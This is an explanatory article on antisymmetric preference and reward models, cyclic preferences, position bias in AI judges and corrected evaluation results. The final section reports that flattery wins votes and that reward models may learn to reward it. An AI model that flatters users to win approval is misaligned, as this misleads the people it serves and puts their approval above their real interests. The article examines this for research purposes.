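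Each hidden neuron in SortNet has a twin that uses the same weights but swaps which option they apply to. The twins' connections to the two outputs are swapped in the same way, and they share a bias. For example, suppose each option has one feature, 3 for A and 1 for B, and a neuron computes 2 × first − second. Its twin then computes 2 × second − first. With A first, the neuron gets 5 and the twin gets −1, and putting B first swaps these values. The same happens in every pair of twins, and because their output connections are crossed, the two outputs swap too. The first output minus the second therefore changes sign when the options are swapped, which makes it an antisymmetric score.

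Rigutini and colleagues prove that if ordinary networks with one hidden layer can approximate a class of functions, networks with tied weights can approximate every function in that class that has the required symmetry. The proof takes an ordinary network that approximates half of the target function and adds a mirrored copy that approximates the other half. The combined network satisfies the tying rules and has twice as many hidden neurons as the original.

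SortNet ranks a collection by using its pairwise comparisons in a standard sorting algorithm. These comparisons need not be transitive, and if they contain a cycle, the ranking can depend on the starting order. When Rigutini and colleagues shuffled the objects and tried different sorting algorithms, the rankings were usually identical and otherwise differed by one to five positions in a thousand. The network had learned to make nearly transitive comparisons from data that supported transitivity.

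The same mirroring works on a whole model. Let g(A,B) be the score from any joint network, including a large language model acting as a judge. Running it in both orders and taking

s(A,B) = ½ [g(A,B) − g(B,A)]

keeps the content part of g and discards the order part. If g is antisymmetric already, the formula returns g unchanged, so it rules out nothing except order effects. Developers can apply it to a finished model, or train the model through the formula, in which case g may keep a large order part that cancels in the subtraction.

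Averaging the probabilities from the two orders is also consistent under a swap, but it gives a different answer from using the content part alone. In the example with scores of 2.0 and 0.6, the model gives A a probability of 88% when A comes first and 35% when it comes second. The average is 62%, compared with 67% from the content part.

Whether a model benefits from being able to represent cycles depends partly on what it predicts. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2023) considers options with numerical labels that vary by chance. If the task is to predict the difference between two labels with the smallest squared error, the best prediction is the difference between the two options' average labels, so subtracting scores is enough. If the task is to predict which label is larger, using the hinge loss, a standard classification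 loss, the best prediction is the sign of T(A,B) − T(B,A), where T(A,B) is the chance that A's label exceeds B's. This prediction is antisymmetric but need not come from scores.

Suppose three dice each have three equally likely faces: 2, 4 and 9 on die A, 1, 6 and 8 on die B, and 3, 5 and 7 on die C. Each die averages 5, so the ideal prediction for the difference between any two is 0. But A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Zhou and colleagues criticise difference-of-scores networks for missing patterns like this, and design an antisymmetric network that can also handle them.

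### Multiplying embeddings

Models that take both options as input together must be run on every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the General Preference Model, which processes each reply only once and can still represent cycles. It converts a reply's representation into an embedding, a short list of numbers, and compares two replies by multiplying their embeddings in a particular way.

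The smallest embedding has two numbers, x and y, which locate the reply as a point in a plane. Up to a choice of sign, the score is

s(A,B) = y(A) x(B) − x(A) y(B)

Swapping A and B exchanges the two products, which flips the sign of their difference. In matrix form, this difference is the product of the two vectors with a skew-symmetric matrix between them, meaning a matrix that changes sign when you swap its rows and columns.

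The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the General Preference Model in which every reply has x = 1 and y equal to its score. The formula then reduces to r(A) − r(B). For example, the two horseshoe replies with scores of 1.4 and 0.4 become the points (1, 1.4) and (1, 0.4), and the comparison is 1.4 × 1 − 1 × 0.4 = 1. The Bradley–Terry model puts all replies on this vertical line, while the General Preference Model can also place them elsewhere in the plane.

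Larger embeddings use several planes. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) expresses the full score as a weighted sum of the scores from each plane, with nonnegative weights that depend on the prompt. Umer and colleagues trace this mathematical form to older work in utility theory, which used it to describe cyclic preferences.

With enough planes, the product can reproduce any antisymmetric table of scores. Zhang and colleagues' proof gives each option in the table a plane of its own. In option J's plane, J has x = 1 and every other option has x = 0, while each option's y is half its desired score against J. When the model compares I with J, the only planes that contribute are J's and I's:

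s(I,J) = ½ (desired score of I against J) − ½ (desired score of J against I)

This is again the formula for the content part. Because the desired scores are antisymmetric, it returns the desired score of I against J. The construction uses 2n numbers per option for a table of n options, but a second theorem shows that n numbers per option are enough when n is even.

The constructions also differ in how much computation they need. The table shows how many times the network must run to compare every pair among 40 options.

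| Construction | Can it represent a cycle? | Network runs for 40 options |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of two scores | No | 40 |
| DirectRanker | No | 40 |
| SortNet | Yes | 780 |
| Joint network run in both orders | Yes | 1,560 |
| General Preference Model | Yes | 40 |

The General Preference Model still has to combine embeddings for each of the 780 pairs, but this takes only a few multiplications per pair.

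### A cycle on a circle

If every embedding in a plane lies at distance 1 from the centre, only its angle matters, and the formula becomes the sine of the first option's angle minus the second's. Put A at 0 degrees, B at 240 and C at 120:

s(A,B) = sin(0° − 240°) = 0.866

s(B,C) = sin(240° − 120°) = 0.866

s(C,A) = sin(120° − 0°) = 0.866

An antisymmetric model can predict that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%. Swapping the two options in any comparison exactly reverses the prediction, but the preferences are not transitive. A single score per option can't reproduce this cycle, because the three score gaps would have to sum to zero and here they sum to 2.598. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these probabilities gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

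Because sines never exceed 1, applying the logistic function directly would cap the probability at 73%. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the score by a constant first. Dividing by 0.1, for example, raises a 70% probability to 99.98%.

They also scale each embedding to length 1 to keep training stable. With a single plane, the model can then no longer reproduce the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and it can distort the strength of transitive preferences. Options on a short arc behave much as if they had ordinary scores, because the sine of a small angle is nearly proportional to the angle, but this fails on a wide arc. With A at 160 degrees, B at 80 and C at 0, A beats B by 0.98 and B beats C by 0.98, but A beats C by only 0.34. The ranking is right, but the predicted preference is weakest between the two options that are furthest apart.

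### A cycle and an option that beats it

A single plane can't represent a fourth option, D, that people prefer to A, B and C. D might be a reply that includes both the dimensions of the horseshoe and the rules of the game, while the other three each lack something different. D beats another option only if that option lies within the 180 degrees clockwise of D, so A, B and C would all have to lie in the same half of the plane. But options in one half are ranked by their angles and can't form a cycle, as A, B and C do. Changing the lengths of the embeddings doesn't help, because the angles alone determine the sign of the score.

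Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021), in *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, prove that this is the only obstacle to representing a tournament in one plane. A tournament records which option wins in every pair, but not by how much. One plane can represent a tournament if and only if the tournament contains no three-way cycle whose members all lose to, or all beat, the same other option.

Many real tournaments meet this condition. Rajkumar and colleagues took 114 tournaments, with 5 to 23 options each, from data on elections, sushi, cars and other subjects, and found that 76 fit in one plane. Two or three planes were enough for the remaining tournaments that had up to nine options. These results concern only the direction of each preference, and matching its strength as well can take more planes.

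*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second plane to represent D. The first plane holds the cycle, with D at its centre, where it scores 0 against A, B and C. In the second plane, A, B and C share a single point, so they score 0 against one another, and D sits 90 degrees ahead of them and scores 1 against each. Adding the scores from the two planes gives a cycle among A, B and C and a win for D over all three.

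Huang and colleagues also state a more general result, that for any fixed number of planes there is a cycle such that no option can beat all its members. Their proof covers only one placement of the cycle, with its members evenly spaced around the same circle in every plane, and shows that no position for D beats every member. If the same cycle is placed differently, some option may beat them all. Their own two-plane example includes such an option, and the members of its cycle have the same scores against one another as in the proof, up to a constant factor.

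The theorems of Rajkumar and colleagues give firmer support for a limit of this kind, but only for much larger patterns. Two planes can't represent eleven options in which each beats five others, any two both beat exactly two of the same options, and a twelfth option beats all eleven. For p planes, the theorems exclude a similarly balanced group of 12(p + 1)² − 1 options together with one that beats them all, if such a group exists. With three planes the group has 191 options, and a reward model rarely has to compare that many replies to one prompt. So the skew-symmetric form with a fixed number of planes can't always represent both a cyclic group and an option that beats all of it, but with two or more planes it can do so when the group is a simple cycle.

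### Splitting the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues' solution is to give the ranking its own term. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds a difference of scores to a skew-symmetric product of embeddings:

s(A,B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + cyclic(A,B)

They compare preferences to the board game L'Attaque, a relative of Stratego. Most pieces have ranks, and the higher rank wins. But the marshal beats the miner, the miner defuses the mine, and the mine destroys the marshal. Ranks describe most of the game, but a model needs something more to describe this cycle.

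In the circle example, if A, B and C have scores of 0 and D has a score of 2 and the same angle as A, the cyclic term for D is 0 against A, 0.866 against B and −0.866 against C. With the scores added, D beats them by 2, 2.866 and 1.134 respectively, and the cycle among A, B and C is unchanged. D would beat all three with any score above 0.866.

The split has a basis in game theory. For a chosen collection of options, let f(A) be A's average score against all of them, including a score of 0 against itself. The transitive part of the comparison is f(A) − f(B), and the cyclic part is the remainder, s(A,B) − f(A) + f(B). For every option A, the cyclic part averages zero over all B in the collection. The first term averages f(A), which cancels the second. The third averages zero because the average of f includes every pair in both orders, and s(A,B) cancels s(B,A). Huang and colleagues also show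 that the split is unique, because any other function whose remainder averages zero for every option can differ from f only by a constant.

This explains the earlier example of choices that no scores fit, with shares of 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 50% for A over C. The observed scores are 1.10, 1.10 and 0. The averages are 0.37 for A, 0 for B and −0.37 for C, and the split is:

| Pair | Observed score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
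|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| C over A | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 |

The cyclic part is a perfect cycle, with each option beating the next by 0.73. The person's overall preferences don't form a cycle, because the transitive part exactly cancels the cyclic part between A and C. The Bradley–Terry fit to the same choices had gaps of 0.34 rather than the transitive part's 0.37, because the fit minimises a different error. The split also depends on which options are in the collection. If most were near-copies of C, the averages would change, and so would both parts.

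In the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, the two terms match this split only if the embeddings average to zero, which makes the cyclic term add nothing to any option's average score. Huang and colleagues checked this in a trained model with one plane and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). That is 0.53 from zero, which is large for embeddings of length 1. The cyclic term can therefore raise or lower an option's average score by up to about half of the largest score it can give in a single comparison, so the scores r alone don't give the whole transitive part.

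The General Preference Model could represent everything the split does if it had one more plane and its embeddings could have any length. Huang and colleagues point out that a difference of scores is equivalent to a plane in which every option has the same x. The advantage of the split is that the model has a ranking built in and doesn't have to learn one. They clip the scores r to a fixed range during training, which limits the gap between scores. The model can therefore place D above a cycle only if the largest possible gap exceeds the strongest cyclic effect.

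### Requiring antisymmetry or encouraging it

Developers can also leave a joint network's architecture unchanged and randomly swap the order of the options during training. This encourages antisymmetry but doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose the person chose A and the network sees the pair in both orders. If c is the content part of s(A,B) and o the order part, the average loss is

½ [−ln σ(c + o) − ln σ(c − o)]

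For a given c, the average loss over the two orders is lowest when the order part, o, is 0. Moving o away from 0 lowers the loss in one order but raises it by more in the other. With c = 0.7 and o = 1.3, the average loss is 0.582. Removing the order part would reduce it to 0.403.

However, training can push the order part, o, toward zero very weakly. When o is small, the gradient with respect to o is about σ(c) × (1 − σ(c)) × o. This is 0.22 × o when c is 0.7, but only 0.007 × o when c is 5, so training hardly corrects order effects in pairs that the model predicts confidently. If each pair appears only once, in one order, the loss for that pair can't separate content from order, because raising either one lowers the loss equally. Random ordering then helps only across many pairs, because position doesn't predict the answer overall. Even if the order part were zero on every training pair,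 it might not be zero on new ones.

Zhang and colleagues report that joint models remain highly asymmetric after training with shuffled pairs, and they attribute this to the design of language models. These models encode the position of each word, and their attention mechanism lets each word use information only from the words before it. The network therefore processes the first reply without any information about the second, but can use both when it processes the second.

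In an antisymmetric network, the losses for the two orders, −ln σ(s(A,B)) and −ln σ(−s(B,A)), are equal, so training on both orders adds nothing. But antisymmetry can't remove an order bias from the annotators' choices. If annotators tend to pick the reply they see first, and replies from one chatbot usually come first, the model will learn to favour that chatbot's style. To prevent this, developers have to randomise the order in which annotators see the replies.

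## What antisymmetry changes in measured accuracy

A model with a large order part can look much better or worse than it is, depending on how its developer arranges the test. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) documents a clear case in its corrections to earlier versions of the paper.

Kirin tested whether small networks could predict which of two replies a person had chosen, using a language model's representations of the replies. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a looped language model, which passes each piece of text through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin kept it frozen and used conversations from HH-RLHF. A small network, called the evaluator, turned the difference between the two replies' representations into a score, and a positive score meant it predicted the first reply. Version 1 of the paper reported that the evaluator identified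 the chosen reply 95.2% of the time. That would be surprisingly high for this kind of data, since Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

### A score that came from the order of the replies

Kirin had put the replies in random order during training, but the test always put the chosen reply first and counted every positive score as correct. An evaluator that always favoured the first reply would have scored 100%.

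For version 3, Kirin scored all 8,552 test pairs in both orders. The evaluator was right 94.9% of the time with the chosen reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs it favoured whichever reply came first. The other shares follow by subtraction:

| Evaluator's picks in the two orders | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The chosen reply both times | 19.1% |
| The rejected reply both times | 5.0% |
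| Whichever reply came first | 75.8% |
| Whichever reply came second | 0.1% |

The evaluator starts by subtracting one representation from the other, but its later layers are not odd functions, so its score can still include a part that depends on the order of the replies. On average, this order part was 1.5 times as large as the content part. The mean of the order part, which Kirin calls the order offset, was +1.26. The content part alone predicted the chosen reply in 64.7% of pairs.

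To check for order effects in version 1, Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders. This is consistent with antisymmetry but doesn't establish it, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. Suppose two pairs have content parts of 0.7 and −0.2, and both have an order part of 1.3. Their scores are 2.0 and 1.1 in one order, and 0.6 and 1.5 in the other. The correlation between the two orders is −1, but all four scores are positive, so the evaluator picks the first reply every time.

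The offset also explains a puzzle in version 1, where accuracy peaked after the second pass through the training data and then collapsed. Kirin had credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping training at the right moment. The corrected figures have no peak:

| Training passes | Chosen reply always first | Random order | Content part only | Order offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 61.4% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
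| 2 | 94.9% | 57.1% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 61.1% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

Making this evaluator antisymmetric would raise its accuracy by the gap between the random-order and content-only columns. The gap is 7.6 points after two passes but only 0.2 after five, because by then training on randomly ordered pairs had removed nearly all of the offset.

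### Scoring a judge in both orders

Many language-model judges give only a verdict, not a score from which developers could extract a content part. Developers can still ask for a verdict with the options in each order. Strict position-swap scoring counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right option both times. A more lenient rule gives half a point when the two verdicts contradict each other. After two training passes, Kirin's evaluator would get 19.1% under the strict rule and 57.1% under the lenient one, compared with 64.7% from its content part.

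Strict scoring also changes the score expected from guessing. A judge that tosses a coin each time gets 25%, and one that always picks the first option gets 0%. A judge that is right 70% of the time in each order, with independent errors, gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so a strict score below 50% doesn't mean a judge is worse than chance. An antisymmetric model always picks the same option in both orders, so its strict score equals its ordinary accuracy, and guessing still gets it 50%. If it beats a language-model judge under the strict rule, some of its lead may come from consistency rather than better judgment.

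Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, used the half-point rule to test six vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Two panels of five professional designers had compared AI-generated graphic designs, such as posters and logos, on nine criteria including typography and colour harmony. The models judged 4,320 pairs, and their scores against the designers' majority choices ranged from 50.9% to 53.9%. They contradicted themselves on 44% to 87% of pairs. Multiplying a judge's share of consistent verdicts by its accuracy on them gives its strict score:

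| Judge | Contradictory verdicts | Accuracy when consistent | Half-point score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5% | 63.0% | 53.0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 53.6% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.9% | 54.6% | 52.8% | 31% |

The three judges have about the same half-point scores. The two larger models are far ahead on strict scores, but the smallest model has the highest accuracy on consistent verdicts. Zhu and colleagues found that, across all six judges, those with more order bias were more accurate when consistent. A likely reason is that a heavily biased judge picks the same image in both orders only when that image seems clearly better, so its consistent verdicts come from easier pairs. Kirin's evaluator fits this pattern, with 79% accuracy on the pairs where it picked the same reply in both orders.

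### Two more errors in the test

Version 1 also reported results for two linear probes, which Version 3 withdraws because they came from a faulty data split. One probe used the difference between the two replies' representations and picked the chosen reply 84.5% of the time. The other labelled each reply separately as chosen or rejected and was right 21.75% of the time, far below chance. Kirin had concluded from these results that the language model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each one.

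Each pair gave the difference probe two examples, chosen minus rejected and rejected minus chosen. Kirin split the examples at random without keeping those from the same pair together, so training examples leaked into the test set as mirror images. Kirin had cited the probe's antisymmetry as a safeguard, but it meant that whenever the probe fitted a training example, it also got the mirror image right.

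The same mistake pushed the single-reply probe below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training data. The two replies shared the whole preceding conversation but had opposite labels, so the probe tended to give the test reply the other reply's label, which was wrong. When each pair was kept entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, the difference probe's accuracy fell to 61.5% and the single-reply probe's rose to 54.9%.

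Version 2 had corrected that division, but it kept only the first 384 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each conversation. The two members of an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, so in long conversations this removed the only part that differed. Of 8,000 test pairs, 649 were identical after the cut, including 34 that were identical before it. An antisymmetric probe must score an identical pair 0, and the test counted every 0 as an error. Counting these ties as half right raises the difference probe's accuracy in version 2 from 56.5% to 60.6%. Keeping the *last* 384 tokens also gives 60.6%.

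### Does the model store a comparison?

After these corrections, the single-reply probe scores the chosen reply higher than the other reply in 60.8% of pairs, compared with 61.5% accuracy for the difference probe. The 95% interval for the gap, −0.2 to 1.7 points, includes zero.

Even a large gap couldn't have answered the question, because a linear probe on differences, like DirectRanker, in effect scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other. The two probes learn from different examples but rank pairs in the same way.

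Kirin therefore ran a more direct test with two small nonlinear networks. One scored each reply separately and subtracted the scores. The other took both replies together, and Kirin made it antisymmetric by running it in both orders. The joint network picked the chosen reply in 65.6% of pairs and the separate network in 64.9%, a difference of 0.7 points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4).

Before training the networks, Kirin decided how to interpret the result. An interval entirely above zero would count as an advantage for the joint network, and one entirely below one point would rule out an advantage of more than a point. The interval met neither condition, so the result was inconclusive. In a secondary test using the representations from all four loops, the joint network scored 0.3 points lower. In another, using a different version of Ouro, the difference was 0.0 points. Both intervals were entirely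 below one point.

Both networks were antisymmetric, so the test measures the benefit of reading the replies together, not of antisymmetry. In the main test, both did best with the smallest size and strongest regularization that Kirin tried, so a wider search might change the result. Nonlinearity gave a clearer gain, with the separate network beating a linear probe by 2.3 points on the same inputs.

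### Designers' choices between images

Networks that compared both images at once predicted the designers' choices more accurately than networks that scored each image separately. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on a frozen vision-language model's representations of the design brief and the images. Changing the size and regularization of the networks that scored images separately made little difference, and the best reached 58.3% accuracy. A network that took both images at once reached 61.1%.

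Zhu and colleagues argue that a difference of scores can't express a rule that depends on features of both images. Their example is an image that wins because its text is legible and the other's isn't. But that rule doesn't need a joint comparison, since each image could get its own legibility score.

Cycles don't explain much of the 58% limit either. The majority choices contained a cycle for about 12% of prompts. With four images per prompt, a cycle forces even the best scalar model to get one of the six pairs wrong, so such a model could still match about 98% of the majority choices. The limit must come mostly from other causes, such as the frozen representations or the small amount of data.

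Most of the gain came from pairs on which the designers split three to two, where accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.2%. On unanimous pairs, which have the most reliable labels, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 65.3%. The gain nearly vanished when the researchers added the judging criterion to the text input. With that addition, the joint network reached 58.6% and the separate one 58.0%.

The joint network's design does not make it antisymmetric, because its inputs include the brief and the absolute difference between the images' representations, which stay the same when the images are swapped. Its gain is therefore modest evidence for comparing images jointly, but it isn't evidence for antisymmetry.

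### Cyclic preferences and standard benchmarks

The General Preference Model has its clearest advantage on simulated cycles. Zhang and colleagues built these from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings of each reply for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They chose three replies so that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. On four such datasets, the General Preference Model predicted every preference correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model got 50.0% to 62.9% right. The Bradley–Terry model predicts each preference from a difference of scores, so it can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, or 67%. The results confirm what the mathematics predicts, but they don't measure how often people's own choices form cycles.

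Huang and colleagues added a fourth reply that beat the other three. The models first learned to recognise this reply, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The exception was a General Preference Model with one plane, which failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model identified the best reply sooner than a two-plane General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy.

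The gains are smaller on ordinary preference data. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench and on its harder successor, RewardBench 2, for models built on language models with 2 billion or 8 billion parameters. It shows the best result where researchers tried several embedding sizes.

| Test and source | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2B (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.85% | 82.29% | – |
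| RewardBench, 2B (Huang and colleagues) | 79.76% | 80.99% | 82.20% |
| RewardBench, 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.56% | 91.90% | – |
| RewardBench, 8B (Huang and colleagues) | 90.46% | 91.14% | 91.99% |
| RewardBench 2, 2B (Huang and colleagues) | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2, 8B (Huang and colleagues) | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

When Huang and colleagues retrained the smaller models, the General Preference Model's lead on RewardBench shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2, mainly because the Bradley–Terry model scored much higher than in the original comparison. On RewardBench 2, the larger General Preference Model had no lead.

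The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model came first in every comparison that included it, but by margins that small design changes can produce. In the 8B version with the larger embedding, removing the requirement that embeddings have length 1 raised the average on RewardBench 2 from 70.67% to 71.25%, above the best result for the full model. Huang and colleagues also stress its performance on questions with several equally good answers, where the 8B model scored 74.51% against 73.53% for Bradley–Terry. That lead is equivalent to one question, since all the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102.

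Umer and colleagues report a much larger gain, but in a policy's win rate on a chatbot benchmark. Their policy's win rate was 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model. They changed both the reward model and the training method, so the gap doesn't measure how much preference prediction improved.

The ability to represent cycles can be a disadvantage when people's preferences fit on one scale. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives a simple example in which annotators compare every pair of replies to a prompt equally often. One method uses only a pair's own comparisons to estimate how likely people are to prefer one reply to the other. The other method scores each reply on its results against all the others. The pair-by-pair method has a higher guaranteed limit on its largest error, by a factor that grows roughly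 with the square root of the number of replies. With 16 replies and 95% confidence, the limit is about 2.4 times as high.

Both methods are antisymmetric, so the advantage comes from the single scale, which lets each comparison inform predictions about other pairs. The example probably overstates how much accuracy neural networks lose without a single scale, because they share weights across pairs even when they can represent cycles. Still, it shows why a more flexible method needn't be more accurate.

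### A direct test of antisymmetry

The Bradley–Terry, General Preference and Hybrid Reward-Cyclic models are all antisymmetric, so comparing them can't show what antisymmetry itself contributes. *Predicting pairwise preferences between TTS audio stimuli using parallel ratings data* (Valentini-Botinhao, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to showing this. It introduces PrefNet, a model designed to predict which of two synthetic recordings of the same sentence listeners prefer. PrefNet was trained on the share of listeners who rated one recording above the other, calculated from side-by-side ratings.

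PrefNet subtracts one recording's features from the other's to get a list of differences, d, and then computes f(d) − f(−d), where f is a further network. This makes the score antisymmetric. The researchers compared it with a version that used f(d) alone, dividing twelve listening tests into four groups and testing on each group in turn:

| Version | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
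|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without antisymmetry | 68.7% | 70.8% | 73.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| With antisymmetry | 72.9% | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.2% | 71.0% |

Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues conclude that antisymmetry helps and say it also made training converge better. The experiment was meant to isolate the effect of antisymmetry, but it may not have. The printed formula for the version without antisymmetry omits the recurrent network that processes each recording's features over time. If the formula is accurate, the two versions differ in more than antisymmetry, but the omission may be a misprint, since the version's name refers to that network.

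Even if the comparison is clean, the gain is hard to attribute to consistency. The network f had only one layer. If that layer is linear, then f(d) = u·d + b, where u is a list of weights and b a constant, and

f(d) − f(−d) = (u·d + b) − (−u·d + b) = 2u·d

The antisymmetric version would then differ only by dropping the constant and doubling the score. Doubling also changes the size of the training steps, which might explain the better convergence. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for the 2.2-point gain, and the antisymmetric version did worse on one of the four groups. Averaging the recurrent network's outputs instead of using only the last one, a change unrelated to antisymmetry, added another 2.9 points.

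PrefNet also beat MOSNet, which predicts ratings for single recordings, in most tests. But the two models had different training data, targets and architectures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of antisymmetry either. Even with antisymmetry, PrefNet was unreliable on new material. After training on the twelve listening tests, its best version scored between 46.6% and 68.2% on seven newer tests with different speakers and mostly newer speech systems.

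### Consistent and wrong

Antisymmetry guarantees that a model's prediction doesn't depend on position, which prevents inflated results like Kirin's 95.2%. The model's accuracy still depends on what it has learned. If an antisymmetric model is right 65% of the time, reversing the sign of every score produces another antisymmetric model that is right 35% of the time.

These studies provide no evidence that antisymmetry improves representations. Kirin and Zhu and colleagues kept the underlying models frozen, so their comparison networks couldn't have changed the representations. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues trained the underlying models, but every model they compared was antisymmetric.

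None of these experiments tested whether antisymmetry helps predict outcomes. Their labels came from workers' choices, designers' choices, listeners' ratings and benchmark preferences.

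## What the learned score captures about quality

Kirin's corrected probes and networks picked the reply the annotator chose in about 61% to 66% of HH-RLHF pairs. How good that is depends on how predictable the choices are. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) got 57% to 62% on the same dataset with small probes, which they describe as close to a ceiling of about 63%, the reported rate of agreement between annotators.

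### What agreement between people implies

The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs, as well as on how often people agree. Suppose that in every pair, 75.5% of people prefer one reply and 24.5% prefer the other. Two people picked at random then agree 0.755² + 0.245² = 63% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular reply is right 75.5% of the time. Now suppose that people are unanimous about 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people still agree 63% of the time, because they agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others, but no model can be right more than 63% of the time. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement rate give a ceiling between 63% and 75.5%.

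This calculation draws both people from the same population, whereas the 63% for HH-RLHF is the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the workers they hired. If the workers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, the highest possible accuracy in predicting the workers' choices could be higher still. A probe with 62% accuracy may therefore miss much of what is predictable about those choices.

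A model that reaches the accuracy ceiling has learned to pick what most people pick, including shared mistakes such as favouring replies with dead links. The model's ranking can still be reliable when the ceiling is low. If 60% of people prefer one reply, a model that always picks that reply matches the majority every time, even though it gets 40% of individual choices wrong.

### The HUMAINE votes

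Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports a similar limit, of about 66%, on a much larger set of choices. Prolific recruits people for research, and HUMAINE is its continuing study of how the public experiences AI. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe the design in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Each participant chooses a topic and talks to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, with every message going to both. The participant then compares the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety, and names an overall winner, with ties allowed on every question. In the data Petrova and colleagues analysed, participants declared a tie in only 10% of comparisons for overall winner, but in 65% for trust, ethics and safety. People can evidently prefer one model overall without noticing a difference in how far they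 can trust the two.

By June 2026 the current run had 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, from 23,707 people in the UK and the US. Prolific tried to predict these votes from measurable features of the conversations, such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, and from quality scores given by a language model. Accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Having a language model read both conversations side by side changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the model also had the participant's earlier reasoning.

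Prolific also had a language model explain choices after seeing who had won, and turned the explanations into features. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points when Prolific scored those features again without revealing the winner. The explanations sounded confident but were rationalisations of a known result.

Prolific doesn't claim that the remaining third is noise, because it has not yet asked the same people to repeat the same comparisons. A single factor explains 65% of the variance across the five ratings. The match between this figure and the 66% accuracy may well be a coincidence, though Prolific suggests it probably isn't. Guessing explains 0% of variance but gets 50% accuracy, and no general rule converts one scale into the other. A better method might exceed 66%.

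Demographics explained very little of how people judged. Prolific's headline finding is that age, country, education and ethnicity explain about 1% of how people judge, but that figure refers to how engaged participants were, measured by how much they wrote in optional comments. Prolific also sorted votes into three patterns: all four specific ratings pointed to the overall winner (about 42% of votes), only some did while the rest were ties (41%), or at least one contradicted it (17%). People tended to repeat the same pattern, but the patterns had almost no association with demographic group (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1).

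Petrova and colleagues had earlier found that, among 28 models, a model's rank differed by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Both findings can be true because many models in the middle of the ranking are nearly tied. A slight difference in preferences between groups, averaged over thousands of people, can reorder these models while barely helping to predict a single vote.

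### How often substance beats flattery

To find out which qualities win votes, Prolific had a language model score each conversation for how well it achieved the user's goal and how much it flattered the user. Prolific then counted "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", in which a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common as cheap wins.

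Most votes were of neither kind. Prolific reports that the gap between the two kinds narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026, while the share of contests decided on surface features rose from 6.6% towards 9%. If those contests are the wins through flattery or length, the two kinds together made up only about a quarter of the votes, and the recent ratio is nearer 1.7 to 1. Prolific attributes the change to competing models becoming more alike in substance, so that flattery or length decides more contests.

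Flattery still wins votes on average. The table gives the factor by which the odds of winning change when one conversation has an advantage of one standard deviation in a feature:

| Feature | All votes pooled | Holding each model's general strength fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Multiplying the odds of winning by 1.12 raises an even chance to 53%, and multiplying them by 1.33 raises it to 57%. A reward model learns from replies and votes, usually without information about which language model wrote each reply. If stronger models also flatter more, flattering replies win partly because they come from better models, and the reward model may attribute those wins to the flattery. The extent of this error depends on how well it can detect the other qualities that made those replies win.

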